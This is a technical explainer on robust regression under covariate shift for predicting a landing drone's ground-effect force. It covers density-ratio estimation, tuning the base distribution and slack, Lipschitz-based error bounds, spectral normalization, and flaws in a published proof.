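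For the same reason, r can be small where data are plentiful. Suppose that 25,000 records cover heights from 0.05 to 1.5 m evenly and the plan is to hover within a band 1 cm wide. The log contains about 170 records from that band, but r there is only 0.01/1.45, or about 0.007, because the plan is so concentrated. With the same θ_y and m, the model predicts 0.24 N instead of 2 N, which is needlessly cautious given that much data.

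### The features and the deep network

The table keeps m fixed at 2 N, but in practice m comes from the fit, and the features determine how tightly the log constrains it. Suppose one feature equals 1 in the quick descents near the floor and 0 elsewhere. These descents make up 1% of the log, so an error of 1 N in the model's average force there changes the corresponding statistic by 0.01 N. A slack of λ = 0.01 N permits that error. If λ = 0, the model's average over those descents has to equal the measured one, however small r is, so the fit raises m to cancel the pull towards μ_0.

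Matching more features therefore makes the model more confident. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows this with a two-class problem in which the source and target only partly overlap. When the model had to match only averages of the inputs, it was confident mainly where the source was dense and the target was sparse. Its log loss on the target was 0.74, compared with 1 for a coin toss. When it also had to match averages of squares and cubes, the loss fell to 0.53, and the model became more confident in the overlap, where the data justified it. The paper then uses kernels to match a very large number of features with moderate computation. According to the paper, the kernel must also be chosen to guard against overfitting, since matching every detail of a small data set means matching its noise too.

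For the drone, Liu and colleagues take the features φ(x) from the last hidden layer of a neural network, and the formulas above turn them into a mean and a variance. The network and θ are trained on the same loss. For a logged state x with measured force y, the gradient passed back to the last hidden layer is proportional to (μ(x) − y)·θ_φ. The factor r cancels here as it did for θ, so training the network also requires no force measurements beyond those in the log.

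The model can predict several force components at once. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* replaces the variances with covariance matrices and uses a deliberately wide base distribution. In the landing example, Liu and colleagues predict all three components of the ground effect, although their landing plan uses only the vertical one.

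When φ is learned, the loss is no longer convex, so different starting weights can lead to different models, and the game is exact only for the features that the network ends up with. The network also still extrapolates in straight lines, so m(x) can grow without limit far from the data. The prediction returns to the base distribution there only if r falls faster than m grows. With m at 40 N, for example, the predicted mean is 6.7 N where r is 0.01 and 0.8 N where r is 0.001.

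The whole procedure, which follows the training algorithm of Guo and colleagues with a network added, is:

1. Compute the residual force y at each logged state x by subtracting the nominal model.
2. Take the states along the proposed landing as the target, and estimate r at every logged state.
3. Choose μ_0, σ_0 and λ, and give θ and the network's weights starting values, with θ_y above zero.
4. For a small batch of logged states, run the network to get φ(x), then compute μ(x) and σ²(x) from the formulas.
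5. Add to θ_y a small multiple of the batch average of μ² + σ² − y², and add to θ_φ a small multiple of the batch average of (μ − y)·φ. Then shrink θ slightly to apply the penalty for the slack.
6. Adjust the network's weights so that φ moves in the direction of (μ − y)·θ_φ.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the model's averages match those of the log to within λ.
8. To predict the force at a planned state, estimate r there and apply the same formulas.

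Step 5 raises θ_y, which narrows the predictions, when the model's average of y² is larger than the measured one. If the planned landing changes, r changes too, and the engineer has to return to step 2. The model may then predict a different force at the same height and speed, although the air has not changed. The predictions are cautious estimates for one landing plan, so it is unwise to reuse them as a general map of the ground effect.

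### Why importance weighting extrapolates boldly

Liu and Ziebart prove that importance weighting, the standard remedy described earlier, is a special case of the game. Suppose the engineer uses the weights to estimate the averages of Φ over the target, and requires Q to reproduce those averages there. This assumes that the statistics of the log carry over fully to the landing once they have been reweighted. The constraint now has weight t(x), the same as the loss, so r drops out of the exponent:

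P(y|x) = P_0(y|x)·exp(−θ·Φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

This formula does not depend on how much data there is near x. With the numbers from the table, the model predicts 1.90 N with a standard deviation of 0.22 N wherever m is 2 N, including states that no pilot has visited. The weights affect which θ the fit selects, and that same θ applies at every x.

At a state with r = 0.01, the robust prediction has mean 0.33 N and standard deviation 0.91 N. The bold model's log loss is lower than the robust model's by 3 if the true force is 2 N, but higher by about 37 if the true force is 0. A player who expects the worst will therefore choose the robust prediction.

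It is hard to tell from the log which of these cases holds. Liu and Ziebart argue that outputs at the fringes of the source distribution could take very different values and hardly change the source statistics. In the landing example, changing the force by 1 N in every quick descent near the floor moves the log's average force by 0.01 N, well within its sampling error. A confident prediction at the fringes has to rely on the assumed form of the model. If physics supports that form, as it does for drag that grows with the square of speed, importance weighting or even plain least squares will beat the robust method, whose predictions return toward μ_0 whatever the form.

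The landing capped at 1 m/s shows how one large weight can strongly influence such a fit. A log of 100 samples contains on average one reading of a quick descent near the floor, and that reading supplies 24% of the total weight. Robust regression does not multiply the training signal from this reading by such a weight.

In the kernel paper, Liu and colleagues cite error bounds for importance weighting that hold only when the average squared weight over the source distribution is finite. Ordinary data can violate this condition. If descent speeds in the log follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.4 m/s, and speeds in the landing follow one with standard deviation above 0.57 m/s, the average squared weight is infinite.

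As a milder remedy than the full game, Reddi, Póczos and Smola start from a biased, low-variance fit and use the weights only to correct it. This keeps most of the fit's stability, so the curve is less erratic, but it doesn't make the predictions more uncertain where data are lacking.

### How the method has performed

In 2016, *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* called the assumptions behind reweighting "highly extrapolative" and reported that the robust approach helped on several regression tasks. Guo and colleagues have since tested the approach on a larger scale and examined what happens when the Gaussian form is wrong.

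For the second purpose they generated outcomes of 0 or 1 from a formula with cubic terms. The 500 training inputs came from a Gaussian centred on 0, and the 500 test inputs came from a wider one centred on 1. Averaged over ten runs, linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.49, robust regression with the usual quadratic statistics had 0.42, and robust regression with the correct cubic statistics had 0.31. All three did worse than predicting 0.5 every time, which would give an error of 0.25. The robust predictions were random draws from the predicted distribution instead of its mean, which probably explains part of their error.

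The larger test was to use a log of one decision rule's choices and the resulting rewards to estimate the average reward a different rule would earn. This is covariate shift in which the input is the situation together with the choice, and the output is the reward. Guo and colleagues built such logs from nine public classification datasets, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. When only the rule changed, estimates that used robust regression were the most accurate in over 90% of 360 test conditions.

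In another 1,260 conditions, the mix of situations also changed. The table shows how many conditions each approach predicted most accurately, first with the true density ratio and then with one estimated from data. The count for each regression model includes versions that combine it with importance weighting.

| Approach | Ratio known | Ratio estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 40 | 60 |
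| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression with r set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, r for the change of rule only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, r for both changes | 607 | 161 |

Setting r to 1 keeps the base distribution but removes the adjustment for shift, and that version rarely wins. The advantage therefore comes from r and not from the pull towards the base alone. Together, the two versions that use r win in 78% of conditions when the ratio is known and 68% when it is estimated.

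These results only partly apply to a landing drone. A reward always lies between 0 and 1, so a base distribution centred anywhere in that range cannot be far wrong, whereas a force has no such limits. The test also scores an average over many predictions, in which errors of opposite sign cancel, while a drone can crash because of one bad prediction near the floor. The last row is the most relevant, because a robot's engineer almost never has the true ratio. In that row, the version that accounts for the whole shift wins 607 conditions with the true ratio and only 161 with an estimated one.

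## Setting how cautious the predictor is

In robust regression, the engineer must supply the base distribution, the slack, the features and the support ratio. If these make the predictor too cautious, the drone never attempts landings it could have managed. A predictor that is not cautious enough gives a false error bound, and the drone may crash.

### The base distribution

Liu and colleagues set e_m, the error the controller has to withstand, to β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the landing. The predicted standard deviation never exceeds σ_0, so e_m can't exceed β·σ_0, however far the landing goes beyond the data. For the simulated drone they chose β = 1 and σ_0 = 1. If they measured force in newtons, the largest model error they could plan for was 1 N. By comparison, the classical formula gives 4.8 N of extra lift for a drone weighing 14.4 N at a quarter of a rotor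 diameter above the floor.

The multiplier β matters too. Even if the errors follow the predicted Gaussian exactly, β = 1 covers only 68% of them and β = 2 covers 95%. Without the Gaussian assumption, guaranteeing 95% coverage takes a β of about 4.5.

A small σ_0 also makes the model ignore sparse data. The table uses θ_y = 10, μ_0 = 0 and a well-supported prediction m of 2 N, as before.

| σ_0 (N) | Mean at r = 0.05 (N) | Standard deviation at r = 0.05 (N) | Standard deviation at r = 0 (N) |
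|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 3 |

If the true force at r = 0.05 is 2 N, the model in the first row is off by more than six of its predicted standard deviations.

If σ_0 is very large, the drone never flies. The exploration algorithm of Liu and colleagues starts with no data, so its first model is the base distribution, and it attempts only landings that would stay safe under an error of e_m. With σ_0 = 5 N and β = 2, e_m is 10 N. Uncorrected, that error changes the drone's speed by 1.7 m/s in a quarter of a second, so even the gentlest landing could exceed the 1 m/s limit at touchdown. No landing passes the check, so the drone collects no data and the model never improves.

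A better base mean can ease this conflict. Guo and colleagues describe the base as a predefined predictor, so it doesn't have to be constant. If μ_0 follows the classical ground-effect formula, σ_0 only has to cover that formula's error, which the engineer can measure with a force sensor under a mounted drone. The formula needs a cap because its output goes to infinity at a height of one eighth of a rotor diameter.

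### Slack and features

The slack λ should match the sampling error of each statistic, which differs greatly between features. If the pilot's log is equivalent to 400 independent readings with a noise of 0.5 N, the average force over the log is uncertain by about 0.025 N, which is a reasonable slack for that statistic. Quick descents near the floor make up 1% of the log. For a feature that equals 1 only in those descents, the same slack permits an error of 2.5 N there. The average force in those descents is known to within about 0.25 N from their four readings, so the right slack for this feature is 1% of that, or 0.0025 N. The theory of Liu and colleagues allows a separate slack for each feature.

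How cautious the predictor is depends on the type of feature as well as the number. The quick-descent feature uses only the four readings from those descents. A feature such as squared speed links fast descents to slow ones, so hundreds of readings from slow descents can produce a confident prediction of m at 1 m/s. This is useful if the force grows with the square of speed, but the prediction is misleading if the flow changes.

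*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) chose the strength of the slack penalty from five values between 2⁻¹⁶ and 1. Ordinary cross-validation would have measured error on the source distribution, so the paper multiplied each held-out error by its importance weight. The resulting score is correct on average for any loss, but it can vary a lot from sample to sample. For the landing capped at 1 m/s, 24% of the score would come from those four readings.

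### Estimating the support ratio

Liu and colleagues estimated r by *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump on every sample and adds the bumps to form a density. For example, if the bump is a box 0.1 m/s wide and 5 of 1,000 independent logged speeds are within 0.05 m/s of a descent speed of 0.9 m/s, the source density there is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05 per m/s. If 40 of 400 planned speeds are in the same range, the target density is 1 per m/s, so r is 0.05. A count of 5 typically varies by about 2 from one log to the next, so r could easily have been 0.03 or 0.07.

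Wider bumps give steadier estimates but extend further past the edge of the data. A Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, centred on a reading at 1 m/s, still has 14% of its peak height at 1.2 m/s. The estimate then assigns density to speeds the pilot never flew. The number of samples needed for density estimation also often grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as Adil and Błasiok note.

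A classifier avoids estimating the two densities separately. The engineer labels the n_s logged states "source" and the n_t planned states "target", and trains a model such as logistic regression to tell them apart. If p(x) is the predicted probability that a state at x came from the source, then

r(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] · n_t/n_s

The first factor is the odds, and the second corrects for the sample sizes. If there are 10,000 logged states and 500 planned ones, in the proportions of the earlier table, quick descents near the floor account for 100 of each. The classifier then gives p = 0.5, so the odds are 1 and r is 1 × 500/10,000 = 0.05. Slow descents near the floor account for 2,000 logged states and 50 planned ones, so the odds are 40 and r is 40 × 0.05 = 2.

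Logistic regression can also give a positive r where the log is empty, such as at 1.5 m/s, because its probability changes smoothly and never reaches zero. Adil and Błasiok proved the first guarantee for using ratios estimated this way to average a bounded function over the target. The guarantee requires the source and target to belong to the same exponential family, such as the Gaussians. The number of samples that suffices for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error multiplies that number by 256.

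Two averages help to check an estimate from either method. The average of r over the planned states cannot exceed 1. The average of w over the logged states equals the share of the landing that the log covers. For the earlier table this is 0.79 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.85, because the log has no data for the other 15% of the landing. If an estimate of w averages 1 for that table, it wrongly implies that the log covers those states too. Both checks can miss errors in individual states, because those errors can cancel in the average.

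### What an error in the ratio does

If r is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the fit does not change. The prediction depends on r only through the product r·θ, so training compensates by dividing θ by that factor. Forgetting the sample-size correction causes an error of this kind, but it invalidates the two checks and any bound that uses W.

Errors in r that differ from state to state do matter. The table shows the predicted standard deviation, in newtons, when r is wrong by a factor of ten at one state, with σ_0 = 1 N and θ_y = 10.

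| True r | r ten times too low | r correct | r ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The standard deviation rises or falls by a factor of about three where data are plentiful, but hardly changes where there are almost none, because σ_0 dominates there. The dangerous error is overestimating r in descents near the floor, where data are sparse. When the true r is 0.05, this error cuts a margin of two standard deviations from 1.4 N to 0.6 N.

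### Ratios without a limit

In robust regression, capping r from above is safer than the common practice of clipping huge importance weights, because it limits the model's confidence. Clipping w limits the model's uncertainty instead. With w capped at 20, r cannot fall below 0.05, so the standard deviation in the example stops at 0.71 N and never reaches σ_0, even at speeds with no data.

A *relative ratio* compares the target with a mixture of target and source instead of the source alone. With a target share of α in the mixture, the relative ratio is w/(α·w + 1 − α), which never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.5, a weight of 20 becomes 1.90 and an infinite weight becomes 2. The relative ratio is easier to estimate because its range is so narrow, but converting it back to a weight magnifies small errors. If the estimate of 1.90 is too low or too high by 0.05, the resulting weight is 13 or 43 instead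 of 20.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) shows how much data is needed to estimate a weight that has no upper limit. It fits the weight with a neural network whose output limit rises slowly with the sample size n. Apart from logarithmic factors, the mean squared error shrinks as n^(−2s/(d+2s)), where d is the number of inputs and s measures the smoothness of the weight. This is close to the best possible rate. For s = 2, halving the error takes about 3 times the data with two inputs and 16 times with twelve. The result requires that the weight grow no faster than a power of the inputs and that very large weights be exponentially rare in the source. Two Gaussians with equal spread and different means break the second condition, and a log of slow descents and a plan of faster ones could differ in much the same way.

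*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates a relative ratio, truncates it and converts it back. The root-mean-square error of the resulting weight over the source shrinks as

n^(−(1 − 4/k)·ι/(2ι+1))

where n is the number of states from each distribution, the average of w^k over the source must be finite, and ι, at least ½, measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. If the average is finite for every k, the two Gaussians included, the rate approaches n^(−1/4) for ι = ½ and n^(−1/3) for ι = 1. With ι = ½ and k = 8 it is only n^(−1/8). The theorem formally covers any k above 2, but at k = 4 or below the stated bound does not shrink at all.

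Using such weights in a regression requires still more states. To reach a near-optimal rate at every smoothness the theory covers, the number of states without force readings must grow as the number of readings to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). For ι = ½ and 10,000 readings, that means about 100 million states from each distribution. The paper argues that unlabelled data are easy to collect, as with text on the web. For a drone, this holds for target states, since a planner can simulate any number of them. But source states come from flights, and nearly every logged state already has a force reading.

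Faulty records also cause problems, because a single tracking glitch can look like a state from an extreme flight. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (Nagumo and Fujisawa, 2025) weights each sample by a function that falls to zero faster than the density ratio grows. The resulting estimate tolerates many outliers if they lie where this weight is small. However, the weighting also reduces the influence of real extreme states, which a fast landing depends on.

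### Too many inputs

With many inputs, r can be tiny almost everywhere. If ten independent inputs each have a ratio of 0.7 at some state, the joint ratio is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, even though no single input has shifted much. Wherever r is this small, the prediction falls back to the base distribution. Liu and Ziebart identified this as a weakness of their original method.

Their remedy is to divide the inputs into groups, which they call views. Features of a group g that has barely shifted get the group's own ratio r_g, and the remaining features keep the joint ratio:

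P(y|x) = P_0(y|x)·exp(−r_g(x_g)·θ_g·Φ_g(x_g, y) − r(x)·θ·Φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

To fit this model, Liu and Ziebart reweight group g's statistics to account for the shift in the other inputs. On public datasets, they treated each input as a group and gave it its own ratio if a Kullback–Leibler measure of its shift was below 0.1.

They also tested the method on sorting documents into six categories. Each document came in two languages, and one of the two changed between training and testing. The table gives the log loss for two of the four language combinations. A uniform guess has a log loss of about 2.58.

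| Method | English and French to German and French | English and German to French and German |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.04 | 6.53 |
| Importance weighting | 10.39 | 6.15 |
| Robust, joint ratio | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| Robust, separate groups | 1.88 | 1.69 |

The joint-ratio model avoided the confident mistakes of the first two methods but was barely more informative than guessing. On a spam dataset with 57 inputs, its log loss was 1.80, while a uniform guess between two classes scores 1. The model must therefore have been confidently wrong on some messages, not just too cautious. Using separate groups cut the loss to 0.85.

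For a drone, attitude and battery charge might form groups with their own ratios if the fast landing leaves them unchanged. Giving height a separate ratio is riskier, because the predictor would then apply the ground effect measured in slow descents to fast ones with full confidence, even though a fast descent may change that effect.

In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) go further and learn features whose source and target supports coincide. They also require that a single predictor using these features can do well on both distributions. Without force data from the fast landing, an engineer can check only that the supports match. A feature that leaves out speed could pass this check while hiding the shift.

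### Calibration on images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, applied the method to images, which have too many input dimensions for kernel density estimation. One network classifies the images, and a second estimates r by learning to tell source images from target images. They train both together, and the second network learns from the classification loss as well as its own. They also add a form of label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities.

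A classifier is *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Wang and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 confidence ranges. On VisDA, where training images are synthetic and test images are real, the gap fell from 9.58% for a network trained only on the synthetic images to 2.15%, and accuracy rose from 55% to 63%.

Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one tuned number, reached 2.14%, but it used the target set for tuning. Its reported accuracy was 77%. Dividing all scores by the same number cannot change which class scores highest, so that result probably comes from a different underlying model.

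On ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for a standard benchmark, the team grouped images by how often people had agreed with the label. In the group with the least agreement, the robust method reduced the gap from 27% to 1.3%, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 26%. Where the robust method's confidence was still off, it tended to be too low.

These numbers support using r to moderate confidence, but they don't show that r is an accurate density ratio. Joint training kept most estimates between 0.1 and 10. In the drone example, a minimum r of 0.1 would keep the standard deviation below 0.58 N even where there are no data. With the ResNet50 network, r averaged about 2.06 or 2.07 in every group of ImageNetV2 target images, although a true ratio cannot average more than 1 over the target. Wang and colleagues warn against using their ratios where true ones are required, and a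 proven error bound requires true ones.

### The case for ordinary fitting

Some theory suggests that correcting for the shift is often unnecessary. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* proves that, if very large weights are exponentially rare, a model fitted only to source data has a mean squared error on the target at most about log n times its error on the source. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected fit sometimes beat corrected fits that used the true ratio.

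*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) restates the known result that if the output really is linear in d inputs, least squares has a squared error of order d·log(1/δ)/(κ·n) on any target, where κ measures how much the training inputs vary in their least varied direction. Because this error does not depend on W, worst-case fitting would only reduce accuracy in this setting.

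The paper adds that this guarantee fails if the linear form is wrong, which may not be apparent from the log. The model that errs by 3 N in quick descents near the floor has a root-mean-square error of only 0.3 N over the log. Even a low average error over the target would not ensure the drone's safety, because one bad prediction just above the floor can break it.

The two approaches differ little where data are plentiful. At r = 0.5, the robust model in the example predicts 1.82 N where an ordinary fit predicts 2 N. They differ more in states with little data, where the choice depends on the evidence for the assumed form and on the consequences of each mistake. Too much caution usually means a slower landing and another test flight, while too little can destroy the drone. That favours the robust fit near the floor, provided the base distribution is wide enough. Ordinary fitting is the better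 choice for the earlier hover within a 1 cm band, where r is small despite plentiful data.

### Tuning on shifted data

The engineer can test these choices by creating a distribution shift within the logged data. Liu and Ziebart did this by splitting each dataset along one input, then sampling each part around a random point on one of its main directions of variation. A version for the landing drone could work as follows.

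1. Cut the log into blocks of several seconds with gaps between them, and assign whole blocks to training or validation, so that near-identical neighbours don't end up in both.
2. Remove most descents faster than 0.6 m/s from the training blocks, and sample mostly such descents from the validation blocks. Make further splits that shift height or thrust.
3. Estimate r for each split and run the two checks on its averages. Adjust the split until low values of r are about as common as in the planned landing.
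4. Fit a model for each combination of σ_0, slack, features and ratio estimator.
5. Group the validation states by r, and count how many measured forces lie more than β·σ from the predicted mean. With β = 2 and 40 independent readings in a group, about two should. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.
6. Reject any combination that fails in any group. From the rest, choose the one with the smallest maximum σ along the planned landing.
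7. Test that choice on a split that played no part in the selection, since the best of many candidates is partly lucky.

The pattern of these misses helps to identify which setting is at fault.

| Misses in validation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly where r is near zero | σ_0 too small, or μ_0 wrong | Raise σ_0 or improve the base mean |
| Mostly where r is between 0.01 and 0.5 | r too high, or features that extend a false pattern | Use narrower bumps or a more flexible classifier, or drop features |
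| Mostly where r is above 1 | Features that cannot follow the force | Add features |
| Almost none, and σ is wide even where r is above 1 | Slack too large | Set the slack separately for each feature |
| Almost none, and r is tiny at most states | Joint ratio over too many inputs | Treat groups of inputs separately |

This procedure can justify a smaller σ_0 only for speeds that the pilot flew. Between 1 and 2 m/s there are no measured forces to validate against, so the engineer should keep the σ_0 derived from physics or bench tests, even if a smaller one passes every split.

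## Bounding the model's error away from the training data

At a descent speed nobody has flown, there are no force measurements to check the predicted standard deviation against. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the two bounds mentioned earlier as Theorem 1 of their paper. The first limits the average squared error over the landing, and the second limits the largest error near the logged states. The published proof has gaps. They are easier to repair for the second bound, which is also the one a controller needs.

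### The average error over the landing

With probability at least 1 − δ, the first bound is

E_t[(y − f̂(x))²] ≤ W·[V + λ + 4M·C + 3M²·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))]

Here f̂(x) is the model's mean prediction, E_t is the average over the landing, λ is the slack and n is the number of samples. The fit term V is the predicted variance at the logged state with the least support. It equals 1/(2·r_min·θ_min + 1/σ_0²), where r_min is the smallest estimated support ratio at any logged state and θ_min is a lower limit on θ_y.

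M is the largest difference between the predictions of any two models in the class. For the proof to hold, M must also be at least as large as the difference between any prediction and any measured force. C is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class. Computing it involves giving every logged state a random sign, finding the model whose outputs correlate best with those signs, and averaging that correlation over many draws. A very flexible class can match even random signs, so its C is large.

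Take W = 5, M = 2 N, C = 0.02 N, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Term | What it accounts for | Value (N²) |
|---|---|---|
| V | Fit to the log | 0.05 |
| λ | Slack in the matched statistics | 0.01 |
| 4M·C | Flexibility of the model class | 0.16 |
| 3M²·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | Chance differences between logs | 0.16 |

The terms add up to 0.38, and multiplying by W gives a bound of about 1.9 N², or 1.4 N root-mean-square. No squared error can exceed M², which is 4 N², so collecting 10,000 samples has only halved the limit known without any data.

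The last two terms make up most of the total, and both usually shrink as 1/√n. A hundred times as much data would lower the bound to about 0.46 N², and unlimited data would lower it to 0.3 N². For the landing capped at 1 m/s, where W is 24, the bound from the same log is 9.2 N², which is too large to be useful.

A large W also raises the fit term. If W is 5, the support ratio can be as low as 0.2 at some logged states. With θ_y = 10 and σ_0 = 1 N, as in the earlier examples, V is then 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the bound is 2.7 N². Keeping V at 0.05 would require θ_y = 47.5, which corresponds to force readings with 0.1 N of noise.

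The earlier example of least squares picking the wrong model shows that the factor W is not just a weakness of the proof. The alternative method of Amortila and colleagues needs a model that is close to the truth at every state. If the engineer knows only that a model's average error over the log is small, no method that picks from the class can avoid the factor.

A bound of 1.9 N² also allows an error of 2 N during almost half of the landing, which could include the moments just before touchdown.

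### The largest error near the data

The second bound concerns a state x at a distance d from the nearest logged state:

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ √V + √λ + (L + L̂)·d

Here f is the true force, L is its Lipschitz constant, and L̂ is the model's Lipschitz constant. Between x and the nearest logged state, a distance d away, the true force changes by at most L·d and the model's prediction changes by at most L̂·d. The remaining two terms are meant to cover the model's error at that logged state.

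Suppose the log ends at a descent speed of 1 m/s and the query is at 1.2 m/s. With L = 2 and L̂ = 1, both in newtons per m/s, the distance term is (2 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.6 N. The other terms, with V and λ as before, add 0.22 N and 0.10 N, so the bound is 0.92 N. For a query at 2 m/s, the bound is 3.3 N.

This bound does not contain W, so it still applies where the log has no data. It also limits the error at every state, which makes it a candidate for e_m, the error the controller has to withstand.

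### Controlling the slope of the model

The engineer can choose L̂. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies rectified linear units, which never increase the distance between two inputs. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

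Shi and colleagues use *spectral normalization* to fix this product during training. After each update, they divide every weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiply it by γ^(1/k), where k is the number of matrices and γ is the intended constant. Their network has four hidden layers and therefore five matrices, so each matrix gets a norm of 1 when γ = 1 and a norm of 2 when γ = 32. The constant applies to the inputs as they enter the network, so rescaling speeds or heights changes its meaning.

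Training code usually estimates the norm by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose so that the vector turns toward the direction the matrix stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the error after T steps as proportional to the T-th power of the ratio between the second-largest stretch and the largest. If the ratio is 0.9, that power is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so a layer normalized by it can stretch its input slightly more than intended. A drone model's matrices are small enough that the engineer can compute their exact norms after training.

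Some projects only penalize the spectral norms in the training loss, as *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does for a quadrotor's residual dynamics. The penalty discourages steep slopes but does not set L̂ to a chosen value, so a proof would still require measuring L̂ after training.

The product of norms is a valid bound but usually a loose one. Suppose the first layer doubles one direction and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. The product of the norms is 4, although the two layers together stretch nothing. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so researchers look for certified estimates in between:

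- SeqLip accounts for how well the stretching directions of neighbouring layers line up. If they were independent and the layers very wide, the product would overstate the constant by a factor of about π at each junction, or 97 for five matrices. Trained layers are not independent, as Luo and colleagues point out.
- LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of an activation function lies between two known limits. It searches for the smallest constant compatible with those limits by *semidefinite programming*, a kind of convex optimization over matrices. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a restricted form of it, because other researchers had found counterexamples to a more general version.
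- LipMIP computes exact constants by integer programming, but only for small networks.

Another method, CLEVER, samples slopes and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest slope. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that CLEVER's estimate is tighter but is not a certificate.

In robust regression, f̂ depends on r as well as on the network, so limiting the network's slope does not by itself limit the slope of f̂. In the earlier table with m fixed at 2 N, the prediction is 1.90 N at r = 1 and 1.00 N at r = 0.05. If r falls from 1 to 0.05 over 0.1 m/s at the edge of the logged data, f̂ has a slope of 9 N per m/s there, even though the network's output is flat. L̂ has to include this slope, which a smoother estimate of r reduces.

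Lowering L̂ too far makes the fit worse. If the force rises by 2 N per 1 m/s over the logged range from −1 to 1 m/s, it changes by 4 N. A model with L̂ = 1 can change by only 2 N, so it is wrong by at least 1 N at one end of the range. The model may well have to extrapolate from that end to predict the force during the fast landing.

### The slope of the real force

L is a property of the air and the drone, so no training method can set it. Logged flight data give only a lower limit on L. If two exact readings at 0.8 and 1.0 m/s differ by 0.3 N, then L is at least 1.5 N per m/s, but the force may rise more steeply between or beyond those speeds. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) also states that, without a sample at every possible input, one can construct a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one. Its lower bound approaches the true value as data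 accumulate, and a user can tune it to exceed L more often, but cannot guarantee that it will.

Noise causes the opposite problem. Two readings 0.01 m/s apart, each with 0.5 N of noise, typically differ by about 0.7 N even if the force is constant. That looks like a slope of 70 N per m/s, so the steepest slope in a raw log is a poor estimate of the true maximum slope.

Estimating how steeply the *error* f − f̂ changes can give a tighter bound. The error's Lipschitz constant is at most L + L̂ and can be far smaller if the model follows the trend of the force. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) estimates this constant by collecting the steepest slopes from repeated random batches, fitting a distribution that has an upper end point, and adding a safety margin to that end point. If the error changes by only 0.5 N per m/s, going 0.2 m/s past the data adds 0.1 N to the bound instead of 0.6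 N.

But the batches have to cover every state where the bound will apply, and the fast landing includes states nobody has flown. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reject such estimates for systems that must never fail, because the measurements used to make the estimate already have to be safe. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) states that the estimate gets harder as the number of inputs grows, whatever the function. The engineer therefore has to assume a value of L from physics, simulation or a bench test. Later flights can show that this value is too low, but they can't prove that it is high enough.

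### Gaps in the published proof

The appendix proves the first bound in four steps, and the first two hold. First, under covariate shift, the average error over the landing is at most W times the average error over the source. Second, for independent samples, the source error exceeds the training error by at most the complexity and sampling terms.

The third step replaces (y − ŷ)² with |y² − ŷ²|, where y is the force and ŷ is the prediction. The replacement is at least as large as the original only if y and ŷ have the same sign. For example, if the force is 1 N and the prediction is −1 N, the squared error is 4 N² but |y² − ŷ²| is zero. Extra lift near the floor nearly always points upwards, but sideways forces can be positive or negative.

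The fourth step then sets the training average of |y² − ŷ²| equal to that of σ² + λ, because training stops when the model reproduces the log's average of y². That match holds for the average over the log, in which positive and negative differences cancel. It does not hold reading by reading, as the absolute value requires. An exact version, which needs no condition on signs, is

average of (y − μ)² = average of σ² + g − 2 × average of μ·(y − μ)

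Here μ is the mean prediction, and g, the remaining mismatch in y², is at most λ in magnitude. The published bound omits the last term, which vanishes if r is the same at every logged state, the slack is zero, and the features include a constant. But robust regression is designed for cases where r varies.

The simplest repair is to skip both steps and replace V + λ with the measured training error. With a root-mean-square training error of 0.3 N, the bound in the example becomes 5 × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16), or about 2.1 N². The repaired bound no longer depends on σ_0 or θ_y. It holds for any model in the class, including an ordinary network, so it is no reason to prefer the robust fit.

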